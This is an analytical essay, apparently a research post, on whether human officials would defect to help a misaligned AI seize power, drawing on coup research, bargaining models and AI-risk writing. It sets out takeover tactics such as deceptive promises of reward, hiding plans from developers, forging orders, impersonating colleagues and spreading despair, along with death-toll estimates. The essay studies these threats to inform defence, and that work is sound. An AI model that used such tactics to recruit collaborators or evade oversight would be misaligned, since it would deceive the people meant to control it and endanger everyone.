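In human transitions, the army can often enforce promises made to it, as a strong court would, because it keeps its weapons after the old ruler has gone. This helps explain why, in Morency-Laflamme's comparison of Benin and Togo, officers were more willing to ally with an opposition whose promises acknowledged their interests.

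Opposition groups in Benin prepared carefully for the national conference of February 1990. Seely, in *The Legacies of Transition*, quotes a participant who describes consultations nearly every night for about a month and says the organizers knew how to contact the army and what the mood within it was. In the final allocation, the armed forces received 17 of the conference's 488 seats. When the delegates declared the conference sovereign, President Kérékou didn't resist, and the army didn't intervene as he lost most of his powers.

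Kérékou, an army officer himself, received the most formal assurance. *The National Conference as a Model for Transition* (Omitoogun and Onigu-Otite, 1996) reports that the conference gave him immunity from investigation into his 18 years in office. After he lost the March 1991 presidential election, the transitional legislature passed an amnesty law. According to *Repercussions (arrests, charges, emprisonment), for those who took part*, the law barred any court from hearing him, even as a witness, and declared that no other law could lift the amnesty. Students demonstrated against the amnesty, and the authorities closed the national university. But the amnesty held, and Kérékou was elected president again in 1996.

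The clause against repeal probably did not protect him, since a later parliament could have changed the law, as India's changed its constitution. But he also had supporters who could make trouble, so a government would have taken a considerable risk by putting him on trial. Omitoogun and Onigu-Otite note that soldiers from his home region still strongly supported him when the conference met, and he had enough voters to remain a serious politician.

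Togo's national conference threatened senior officers with forced retirement and arrest. The army continued to support President Eyadéma, and in late 1991 soldiers loyal to him launched a coup in the capital. He remained president until he died in 2005. civilresistance.info lists Togo with Zaire and Gabon as countries where the opposition obtained a national conference but did not replace the ruler.

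Benin and Togo differed in more than assurances. Benin was bankrupt, Kérékou had cut military allowances, and France and the international lenders made aid conditional on reform. Togo exported phosphate, much of it to France, and Eyadéma had filled his army with loyalists. France relaxed its demand for democracy in its former colonies at a summit in 1991, and the coup in Togo came six days later. The comparison therefore fits the view that credible assurances matter, but we can't use it to determine how much they matter.

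Niger and Congo, where national conferences also created interim governments, show more clearly what enforces a promise to soldiers. Officers there did not have to trust the politicians, because they could punish them. Both armies threatened to overturn the new government if it didn't meet their demands. Niger's prime minister raised money to pay the army's overdue wages, and Congo let its army hold its own conference.

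A misaligned AI could easily copy the opposition's tact in Benin by learning what officers feared and making promises that addressed those fears. But once its machines could defeat their soldiers, officers who had helped it could no longer use those soldiers to make it keep its promises.

### Bargains while power is shifting

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* studies commitment problems between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. Because war destroys resources, both sides should be able to find a division of those resources that each prefers to fighting. They may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

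Trust is especially difficult when one side is becoming stronger. In an example with invented numbers, humans and an AI divide 1 unit of resources in each of two periods. War in the first period would destroy 20 percent of the resources in both periods and give the winner the rest. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 90 percent chance in the second.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total. The AI can expect 0.08 in each, or 0.16 in total. If both sides make peace now, the AI could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting in the second period, so it would leave humans at most 0.28 then. Even if the AI let humans have everything in the first period, they would get only 1.28 in total, less than the 1.44 they expect from fighting now. Both sides would do better with a binding deal that gave humans 1.6 and the AI 0.4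 over the two periods, but the AI can't credibly promise to accept so little once it is stronger.

The problem is worse for an official because his own help may shift power to the AI. Goldstein gives the example of a bargain over an off-switch, where control of the switch also determines which side can enforce the bargain. An official who disables the switch gives up his means of making the AI keep its promise. He could help in stages and demand a reward at each one, but he would have nothing to withhold after the last.

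Goldstein also argues that humans and AI may lack the similarities that help human enemies limit a war. Both sides in a human war have cities, civilians and prisoners, so each can treat the other's the way it wants its own to be treated. An AI may have nothing equivalent. For example, human rulers often guaranteed a treaty by sending family members to an ally's court as hostages, but an AI has no family to send.

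He suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, giving AI systems territory or property and contract rights, and including them in democratic institutions. These proposals are meant to prevent war between AI and humanity, but some could make defection more attractive. If a limit on capabilities kept an AI dependent on people for longer, officials would have more reason to believe it would keep rewarding them.

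### Reasons an AI might pay

Some people expect AI systems to be better than humans at keeping bargains. If you were oppressed by an alien species that was building AI, and the aliens were as bad as humans at coordinating and keeping promises, you might side with their AI. It would have a decent chance of rewarding you, while even well-meaning aliens might be unable to. By the same reasoning, a human who helped an AI might hope for a reward.

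But if an AI could make believable promises to collaborators, it could presumably make them to everyone else. It could sell its work, acquire property and gain influence lawfully, while people retired on the wealth it produced. If it recruited officials for a takeover instead, that would show that it either couldn't make such a bargain with the public or wanted more than the bargain would give it.

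An official also couldn't tell from an AI's good behavior in the past whether it would keep a promise of reward. An AI that wanted all the power would have reason to keep its promises for as long as governments could shut it down, and so would one that wanted to live peacefully alongside people. Their behavior would differ only after governments had lost the ability to punish them.

A better reason to expect payment is that it would be cheap. Giving a thousand defectors $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, less than a hundred-thousandth of current world output. A victorious AI could therefore pay even if it had only a very weak preference for keeping its word.

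Without any such preference, an AI that no longer needed people would have no reason to give even this much, as Mohseni's model implies. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a proposal for making deals with AI systems, notes that most humans value extra resources much less once they have a lot. Some AI systems might value every additional unit equally, and those systems would have more reason to take over. The AIs most likely to need defectors could therefore be among the least willing to reward them.

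If the AI pays in advance, which Thompson's model also includes, officials don't have to predict what it will want later. Intelligence services often pay agents as they go. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, arrested in 1994, received more than $2 million from Moscow while he was still in his job. But the AI can only pay in advance with what it can provide before it wins, and the payment must be something it can't take back. Money in a bank might be worthless under the AI's rule, whereas an operation for a sick child would keep its value.

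In Myerson's model, an advance payment can also be a signal. Before a new captain fights, an absolute ruler can win him over by paying him the wages he would expect to earn until the next challenge. This convinces the captain that the ruler hasn't hired more people than he will want to keep. The signal works because it is expensive, so if an AI could steal large sums or earn them easily, an official would learn little about its plans from a generous payment.

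Paying in advance also shifts the commitment problem to the official, who could take the money and do nothing, or report the offer. The AI could pay in installments, or threaten to expose him. Either approach might work well for a service that takes months, such as passing on information, but less well for a single decision on the day of a takeover.

An AI might also want to keep its promises for their own sake. Developers train AI systems to be honest, and a system could acquire a strong commitment to keeping its word even if its other goals turned out badly. But an AI planning to take power would have to hide the plan from its developers and mislead many other people, so the official would have to believe that it was making an exception for him. Human conspirators sometimes deceive everyone but each other, though they usually still need each other afterwards.

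Even an AI that didn't value honesty might gain by becoming a reliable promise-keeper. Derek Parfit described a similar situation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man stranded in the desert offers a passing driver a reward that he can pay only once he is home. He knows that once home he would have no reason to pay, and he can't lie convincingly, so the driver leaves him there. He would do better if he could become someone who keeps his promises. An AI could benefit in the same way, but only if officials could see that it had changed, because otherwise pretending to have changed would work just as well.

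Inspecting the AI's code or training might reveal the change. The compensation proposal suggests that advanced AI systems could make verifiable commitments by altering their own source code. Other AI systems may be able to check such commitments, but an official would find it much harder. Goldstein points out that current training methods produce systems that are difficult to interpret and may behave unpredictably outside the situations they were trained on. An AI ruling without any human opposition would be in a very unfamiliar situation.

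An official would probably need specialists to inspect the AI, and he would have to hide the purpose of the inspection from his colleagues. If the specialists' methods could establish that the AI would reward traitors, its developers would probably discover its plan for a takeover with the same methods. The AI could also retrain itself or build a successor after it won, so the system the official had inspected would not be the one deciding whether to reward him.

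Dealings between AI systems could substitute for inspection. If several of them had to cooperate after a takeover, they might form something like Myerson's court and stop trusting any member that cheated its human helpers. But Myerson notes that courtiers may not care if the leader cheats people they regard as alien, and AI systems could easily regard human defectors that way.

His theory allows a more hopeful possibility, because a court can enforce any obligation its members treat as binding. Weaker AI systems might insist on honoring promises to humans if they feared that the strongest system would otherwise betray them next. But they could protect themselves more directly, without helping the humans, by making sure each of them kept some power after the takeover.

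### What officials would believe

Except for payment in advance, all of these reasons require an official to predict what an AI will do when nobody can punish it. He may well get this wrong. An AI that intended to pay nobody could recruit as many people as an honest one if they trusted both equally.

Some human tyrants have turned on the supporters who put them in power. Myerson mentions Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, and argues that such regimes can arise only if their early backers misjudge them. He regards these cases as exceptional. But officials would have no earlier AI takeovers to learn from, so they might misjudge an AI more often than supporters misjudge human leaders competing for power.

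Secrecy would make deception easier. An AI that recruited officials one at a time would be in the position of Myerson's absolute ruler, none of whose captains can see how he treats the others. It could promise the same ministry to twenty people, and none of them could check without admitting to treason. It might also spend months doing small favors for an official, such as helping his career or giving him reliable information, before asking for anything serious.

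The promise could also come through a human. An official who would never trust an AI might trust a general he had known for twenty years. The general might be sincere, because the AI had deceived him too.

How much belief matters depends on what an official expects if the promise is broken. Suppose the officer in the earlier inequality thinks that, if the challenger wins, a cheated defector would fare as badly as a loyal official. If he puts the chance of payment at 70 percent, he defects once the challenger has about a 63 percent chance of winning. If he puts it at 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 92 percent. An AI could therefore gain a lot by seeming trustworthy, whether or not it meant to keep its promises.

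On the other hand, an offer from an AI would show the official that the AI was already deceiving the people meant to control it. He could demand payment first, or report the offer and hope for a reward from his own side. Governments could also send fake offers to test their officials, as police forces do in anti-corruption operations, so anyone who received an offer would have to wonder who had sent it.

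These reasons for suspicion would probably deter a careful official with time to think, but they would have less effect on someone who was frightened, already compromised or convinced that the AI was about to win. The theory therefore gives good grounds for doubting an AI's promises, but we can't conclude from it that few officials would accept them.

### Human promises to AI systems

Humans have a similar problem if they want a misaligned AI to help them prevent a takeover. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AI systems that cooperate. They would receive some of the payment immediately, for admitting that they are misaligned, and much more later, once humans could safely check what each system had done.

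The proposal sets out when such an AI would cooperate. Let C be the value it places on the compensation, T the value it places on an AI takeover, w the chance that humans win, and e the chance that its own defection would make them lose. It cooperates if

C × w > (T − C) × e.

With invented values of C = 20, T = 100, w = 0.6 and e = 0.05, the left side is 12 and the right side is 4, so the AI cooperates. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that humans will deliver the promised reward, C is effectively 5. The left side then falls to 3, the right side rises to 4.75, and the AI defects.

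Humans would also be tempted to break their promise after winning. They might not want to spend money on goals that seemed pointless to them, and a future government might not feel bound by what an AI company had offered. But unlike a secretive AI, humans can publish their promises, set money aside in advance, and build a record by paying the first systems that come forward. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping that promise would give an AI public evidence that humans would honor a much larger one, though not proof.

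Human winners would also still have to live with one another, under laws and courts they had reason to maintain. If those courts protected payments to AI systems, any one company or government would find it harder to break its promise to pay. That protection would depend on other humans caring about it, since an AI could be as alien to a human court as a human defector would be to a group of AIs.

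## Whether elites could escape the fate of other people

An obvious objection to all of this is that nobody would help an AI that was going to harm everyone, himself included. The objection has four premises:

1. If the AI wins, it will harm all humans.
2. It will treat the people who helped it no better than anyone else.
3. The official believes both of these things when he makes his choice.
4. He gets nothing else from helping, such as payment in advance or the satisfaction of having served the AI.

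Writers on AI risk mostly argue about whether a misaligned AI would be catastrophic for humanity, but whether its helpers would fare better than everyone else matters more to someone deciding whether to defect. An AI could kill billions of people and still keep its promises to a few hundred helpers, or it could leave everyone alive and give its helpers nothing extra.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans. The difference between "all" and "almost all" could matter a great deal to an official, though it hardly matters for most purposes. If an AI killed 99.9999 percent of people, about 8,000 would survive, enough to include every minister and general who had helped it.

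### Everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. They think this could happen without the AI hating people. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

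In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that being able to leave people the Earth would not give an AI a reason to do so. He is answering the common reply that an AI could easily spare the Earth because the solar system is large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he would not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Yudkowsky accepts that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight reaching Earth, would be enough to run every human body, but says the AI would still need a reason to use the power that way.

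An AI might care about people slightly, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would save them. In an online supplement to their book, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them. They call it unlikely that an AI would keep some happy humans in a "terrarium", but don't give a probability.

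An AI might also kill people deliberately, for example because survivors could build a rival AI, as Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin doubts in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that an AI could win so cleanly. If one did, a shelter would not save an official, and having helped the AI would save him only if it made an exception for him.

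### Everyone lives but loses power

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, thinks extinction is much less certain. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the expected death toll is about 50 percent of people, with about a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. The first figure is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would survive. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

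Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of building up industry. But he thinks keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even slight concern for people might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. It could acquire this concern in training, or it could expect others, such as aliens it might meet, to reward it for sparing humanity. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* similarly suggests that a misaligned AI might preserve humans as a hedge against encountering others.

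Greenblatt puts the chance of some such motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. This leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He guesses that the takeover itself would still kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial expansion did not cause extinction.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. One critic, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, compares such an AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches rather than spending 1 percent of his money on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a living Earth might give it up for one more galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up a small fraction of its resources, however large they are, as people might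 leave a weaker species alone even if they could profit from its planet. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce, if it produced either. In the same discussion, Greenblatt raises his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25 to about 35 percent.

Another reason for hope is that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Commenters object that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI might not. Greenblatt answers that mass killing can provoke resistance, so an AI might prefer to build power gradually.

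In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans toward thinking that an AI that seized power would rule better than a human who did. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and he thinks these systems are less likely than humans to be sadistic or vengeful. A takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but its other values might still be good. But he warns that future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that do not reward kindness.

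If Davidson is right, officials would have less to fear from an AI victory but little to gain by bringing it about. A ruler that didn't want revenge would have little reason to punish people for their loyalty to the old government.

### The AI spares only some people

An AI might keep a few people alive and kill the rest. Greenblatt suggests it could spare people to keep human allies during a transition. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI uses recruited collaborators to help it defeat what remains of human governments, and eventually confines the few surviving people to managed environments.

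In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin also allows that some people could survive, but he expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He thinks people who saw their habitat being destroyed would fight back, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just the right force to kill half the passengers.

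Levin puts a 29 percent chance on extinction or only a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in "zoo-like conditions", 8 percent on superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent on it killing fewer than 1 percent. These estimates include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die on average.

Even if some people survived an AI takeover, helping the AI might not be what saved them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that forecasters in a tournament on existential risks often argued that killing nearly all humans would be very difficult. Some people might survive because they lived somewhere remote, and an AI that kept a small population to study might choose people for their health or genetic variety.

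Officials would have a reason to defect only if the AI chose survivors based on who had helped it. Neither Greenblatt nor Levin estimates how likely that is. An AI that had already won could at least check who had really helped, as *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* expects humans to do with cooperative AI systems.

### Equal treatment

The earlier inequality shows why the second premise matters so much. Suppose an AI victory means death for everyone, which an official values at −100. Defectors and loyal officials both get −100, whatever the AI has promised, so the treatment gap is −100 − (−100) = 0. The gap is also 0 if the AI would let everyone live comfortably without power, at a value of 5 each. In both cases, an official who can't affect the outcome gains nothing by defecting if the AI wins and, with the army officer's numbers, loses 30 if it doesn't.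 However likely an AI victory is, defecting is no better for him than staying loyal, just as officers gain nothing by joining one of Paine's radical challengers.

If the AI is almost certain to win, though, even a small favor in advance could change an official's mind, because the incumbent is unlikely to survive to punish him.

### When a poor promise is enough

Now suppose that the AI promises to spare the official and give him a good position, and he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will. As before, S = 10, P = −20 and R = 15. A broken promise means death, as does loyalty if the AI wins, so B = N = −100. With c = 0.1, the treatment gap is

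0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−100) − (−100) = 11.5.

If he can't affect the outcome, he defects once q passes 30 / 41.5, or about 0.72. These numbers only illustrate the logic of the choice, because nobody knows how an official would value such outcomes or how likely he would think the AI was to keep its word.

When a cheated defector fares as badly as a loyal official, the gap simplifies to c(R − N), so it widens as N gets worse. In the earlier example, where defeat would cost a loyal official only his career and perhaps his freedom, the same one-in-ten promise worked only above a 92 percent chance of victory. An AI that an official expects to kill everyone else can recruit him with a less believable promise than one he expects to be merciful. The promise still has to be somewhat believable, since at c = 0.01 the threshold rises to about 96 percent.

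People have acted on desperate hopes like this. In the summer of 1942, the Germans deported most of the inhabitants of the Warsaw ghetto to the Treblinka death camp. They made the ghetto's Jewish police round people up for the trains, and promised to exempt the policemen and their families. In September, they sent most of the policemen and their families to Treblinka too. The policemen acted under threat of death, so they are not morally comparable to a minister who chose to help an AI. But they probably could not have stopped the deportations, and an unreliable exemption was the only protection they were offered.

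### Officials who can change the outcome

A pivotal official might be the only person who can cut the power to an important data center in time. Suppose that the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning if he stays loyal and a 70 percent chance if he defects. With the AI numbers, his expected payoffs are:

- Defection: 0.7 × (−88.5) + 0.3 × (−20) = −67.95.
- Loyalty: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23.

Here −88.5 is what a defector can expect if the AI wins, averaging over whether it keeps its promise. With the original human numbers, he can expect 10.5 if the opposition wins, and the payoffs are:

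- Defection: 0.7 × 10.5 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.35.
- Loyalty: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4.

The official stays loyal in both cases, but the human opposition comes much closer to winning him over, since it could do so by raising its offer from 15 to 21. The AI would have to offer more than 650 if he still saw a one-in-ten chance of it honoring the offer. It could also win him over with an offer of 15 by convincing him that the chance was about 66 percent.

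The prospect of sharing everyone else's fate deters officials from helping a misaligned AI if their help could change the outcome, because they would be endangering themselves. An official who can't affect the outcome only has to consider how best to survive it. The shared danger deters him only if he doesn't expect the AI to treat its helpers better than everyone else.

This matters even if his influence is not decisive. At q = 0.8, an official with no influence would accept the AI's one-in-ten promise, but an official whose help would raise q to 0.85 would do slightly better by refusing.

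The two kinds of defector would also want different outcomes after defecting. A general who has joined a human opposition wants it to win, since he can expect 10.5 if it does and −20 if it doesn't. An official who has accepted the AI's offer still does better if the AI loses, because prison is better than a 90 percent chance of death, so he has a reason to promise help and then do as little as he can. But if the AI could later check what he had done, he might lose his reward by holding back.

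So the officials who could help an AI most may be the hardest to recruit with a promise it would probably break. They include some of the people who control scarce inputs, who have the most bargaining power in Mohseni's model. This is reassuring only if these people know how important they are. The head of an AI company might tell himself that another company would build the same system anyway, and so reason as if he had no influence.

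Shutdown rules affect this too. In the earlier example, five officials each have a 20 percent chance of failing to act. If all five must agree to a shutdown, the chance of failure is 59 percent when a given official agrees and 100 percent when he refuses. If any one of them can order it alone, his refusal raises the chance from zero to 0.16 percent. The second rule is much safer against independent failures, but it gives each official less reason to think that his loyalty matters.

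### The collective action problem among elites

Officials who each have little influence may together decide the outcome. Suppose there are fifty of them, and each defection raises the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, from 30 percent if they all stay loyal to 80 percent if they all defect. With the same payoffs as before, each official's expected payoff is −23 if everyone stays loyal and −74.8 if everyone defects, so all of them would prefer that everyone stay loyal.

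All fifty officials could still end up defecting. An official who expects the others to stay loyal does best by staying loyal too. But if he expects at least 44 of the other 49 to defect, he does better by defecting, because the AI will probably win and he wants his small chance of rescue. The AI might therefore get all fifty to defect by convincing each official that the others had already agreed. Coup plotters do something similar when they announce on the radio that the generals support them.

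In this example, the officials would be safe if they could trust one another. Trust would not be enough against a stronger AI. If the AI had a 75 percent chance of winning before anyone defected, each official would gain slightly by defecting even if he was sure that nobody else would. If all fifty defected for this reason, they would make their own deaths more likely. To prevent this, they would need to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to punish defectors more severely or to reward those who reported an offer.

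The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to act in their common interest, partly because each member bears more of the loss when they fail to contribute. A few people who share control of a data center may also know each other well enough to notice when one of them behaves strangely. Hundreds of officials in different ministries and countries would find this much harder.

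### Officials who disbelieve the danger

An official acts on what he believes an AI will do, so a real danger restrains him only if he takes it seriously. Informed people disagree about the danger. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human values, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system existed.

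A pivotal official who doubts that a misaligned AI would kill nearly everyone may still refuse to defect to it. Suppose he is offered 25 instead of 15. He would accept this from a human opposition, since he could expect 6.25 from defecting and 4 from loyalty. He then learns that the challenger is an AI. He thinks it will probably behave like a human opposition, but that it might kill nearly everyone, in which case he would have only a one-in-ten chance of being spared. With the other numbers unchanged, he refuses if he puts the chance of the deadly outcome above about 5 percent, and accepts if he dismisses the possibility entirely.

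He might also expect an AI to rule very well. If he thought it would give everyone a life worth more than 32.5, compared with the 10 he has now, he would help it take power without any special reward. This reasoning would not persuade an official without influence, because the treatment gap would still be zero. But a pivotal official can defect because he prefers a world ruled by the AI, so an AI seeking his help would have a strong reason to encourage his belief that it would rule well.

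### Officials who care mostly about the near future

An old official may have less to lose from an AI victory, so his own survival may give him less reason to resist it. Suppose he expects to live only a few more years and values death after an AI victory at −20 instead of −100. If he is pivotal, loyalty beats defection by about 19, compared with 45 before.

Age has the opposite effect on an official who can't change the outcome. The AI's promise is attractive to him mainly because it might save his life, and an older official has fewer years left to live. The treatment gap falls to 3.5, and he needs a 90 percent chance that the AI will win, instead of 72 percent.

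This assumes that his other payoffs stay the same. Prison might also matter less to a man with a few years to live, which would make defection easier. If age reduced every gain and loss in the same proportion, it would not change his choice.

An official who cares only about the near future could treat the AI much like a human challenger, even if he expected it to kill people eventually. The AI would have reason to keep most people alive as long as it depended on human workers, and he might not care what happened after that. The AI might also offer to extend his life. One commenter on Greenblatt's post notes that everyone now alive will die anyway without extraordinary medical advances. A dying official might side with the AI for a small chance of treatment, a deal that someone younger would refuse.

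### Family and country

Most people would not want to outlive everyone they love. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that people commonly don't want a superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. An offer to save only the official might therefore be worth very little to him. If he valued surviving without his family at −60, the one-in-ten promise would create a treatment gap of only 4, and he would need an 88 percent chance of AI victory to accept it.

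An AI could extend the offer to his family. If he valued the family's deaths, including his own, at −300 and their survival in safety at 15, the gap would rise to 31.5. If he had no influence, he would then defect once q passed about 0.49. If he were pivotal, however, his love for his family would make him much more determined to resist, because helping the AI would put them in greater danger.

Even a minor official has reason to consider his own influence if he cares about people in general. There are about eight billion people, and Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill half of them on average. By that estimate, an official who raised the chance of a takeover by a tenth of a percentage point would cause about four million deaths in expectation. He could reasonably ignore such a small change in his own chance of survival, but if he cared about other people, he couldn't reasonably ignore those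 deaths.

The effect of loyalty to a country is less predictable. A president might refuse an offer that benefited only him but accept one that promised to spare his people, especially if he feared that a rival government would accept a similar offer first.

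## Which findings about defection still apply

A president might accept an AI's offer because he expects a rival government to accept it first. He would be reacting to other people as much as to the AI, and much of the research on defection is about reactions of this kind. Findings that depend only on officials' beliefs about one another, or on their grievances against the incumbent, should still apply when the challenger is an AI, but findings that depend on the challenger's own characteristics, such as its need for soldiers, may not.

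The test is hard to apply. Officials may watch one another closely because they expect the winner to reward its supporters, and then the finding still depends on the challenger.

### Thresholds

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA concluded in a study that the shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the shah's fall, but in spring 1978 he was telling close associates that the shah would put down the unrest.

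Kuran's explanation is *preference falsification*. People who dislike a government pretend to support it for as long as the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person chooses a public position by weighing the rewards and punishments for supporting each side against the discomfort of publicly supporting something he privately rejects. The rewards and punishments favor a side more as it grows. Each person ignores his own effect on the outcome because it is so small.

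A person may switch sides once the opposition grows large enough. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had earlier used this idea to analyze riots. He defined a person's *threshold* as the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten officials have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The official with threshold 0 defects without waiting for anyone. The official with threshold 1 then defects, which makes two defections, enough for the official with threshold 2. The cascade continues until all ten have defected.

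If the official with threshold 1 becomes slightly more cautious and his threshold rises to 2, the official with threshold 0 still defects, but nobody follows. There is one defection instead of ten, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Even someone who knew almost exactly how discontented the officials were could not have predicted which outcome would occur.

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the same idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where communist governments looked invincible because people hid their dislike of them. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests his theory with computer simulations, treats such cascades as possible but rare. A long period of calm therefore doesn't show that an incumbent's officials are loyal, but not every small defection will spread.

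These thresholds seem to pass the sorting test, since they describe how officials respond to one another. But Kuran's cascades also depend on people hiding what they think. Many Iranians hated the shah, but perhaps few officials secretly want an AI to rule them. They might instead hide the belief that nobody can stop it. A security chief who says in meetings that containment is working may privately think it has failed, and so may most of his listeners. If one of them resigned or moved his family out of the city, the others might discover how many shared his doubts.

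Kuran's model also gives a reason to expect a weaker cascade. In his model, the rewards of joining a movement include the camaraderie, social support and sense of importance that its members give one another. An official who secretly helped an AI would get little of this unless the AI had a human movement behind it. The discomfort of betraying one's principles would also slow a cascade. Some of the shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he fell, which Kuran attributes to the strength of their private views. Officials who felt as strongly about human government might never defect, and the ten-person example suggests that one such person in the right place can stop a cascade.

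### Making victory look certain

Singh's *Seizing power* uses a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain how plotters win soldiers over. Singh found that a coup's success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to make their control look complete and their victory inevitable.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They felt responsible for their soldiers and wanted to be on the side more likely to win. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which people try to do what they think most others will do.

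The same tactic can defeat a coup. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. Yeltsin's side spread claims that officers and soldiers were abandoning the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off their attack on the parliament building.

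Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his dataset leaves out everything before 1950. Two earlier coups fit his theory less well:

- In the plot of July 1944 against Hitler, both sides assumed that German soldiers would not turn against him while he was alive. Once officers learned that he had survived, the plotters' claims of universal support stopped being credible.
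- In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had started to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put them down.

In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had taken power, roughly the approach that Singh's theory predicts will work. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Claims of certain victory seem to work best when people cannot quickly check them and have no source they trust more.

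An AI might be much better than human plotters at controlling what officials see. The Turkish plotters sent everyone the same broadcast, but an AI could send each official a different story suited to his fears. It could also forge orders and imitate colleagues' voices, and if an official called a friend to check, the AI might intercept the call and pose as the friend. A message like Erdoğan's would then persuade fewer people, because they would have to consider whether it was fake.

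Officials who knew that an AI could do this might distrust every message, including genuine orders from their own side. This confusion would help the AI if their standing instructions were to wait when they couldn't tell what was true, but it might hurt the AI if the instructions were to shut systems down. Officials who could meet in person would be harder to mislead.

False certainty about who will win has a more basic limit, because it gives people a reason to switch sides only if they expect the winner to treat supporters better than opponents. The winner of a coup in Ghana would go on to command the army, so officers had an obvious reason to be on the winner's side. An AI might not treat its supporters any better than its opponents.

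The officer in the earlier example defects to a human opposition once its chance of winning passes 59 percent. Suppose its chance starts at 30 percent and each defection adds five percentage points. Leaving aside his own effect on the outcome, he defects once six others have, so his threshold is six. If the challenger is an AI that would treat defectors and loyal officials the same, no number of defections would lead him to defect.

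Belief in an AI's victory could still cause defections without a treatment gap, for example if the AI paid in advance or the official already hated his government. It could also make people abandon their posts. A guard convinced that the AI had won might go home to his family because his post was dangerous and staying seemed pointless. His absence would help the AI even though he expected nothing from it. An AI that couldn't make believable promises might therefore gain more by spreading despair than by trying to recruit people.

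### Safety in numbers

Granovetter notes that a rioter is less likely to be arrested when more people join the riot. Officials have a similar reason to wait for others to defect first, since an incumbent can't easily imprison most of its own staff. If each earlier defection reduces a defector's punishment by 3 on the scale used before, the officer's threshold for joining the human opposition falls from six to four.

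This protection comes from the limits of the incumbent's power to punish, so it should apply whoever the challenger is. But a defector also needs the challenger to accept him. A human opposition usually welcomes latecomers, because every unit that joins is one fewer to fight. An AI might need only the first three officials who could give it access to a network, and gain nothing from a fourth.

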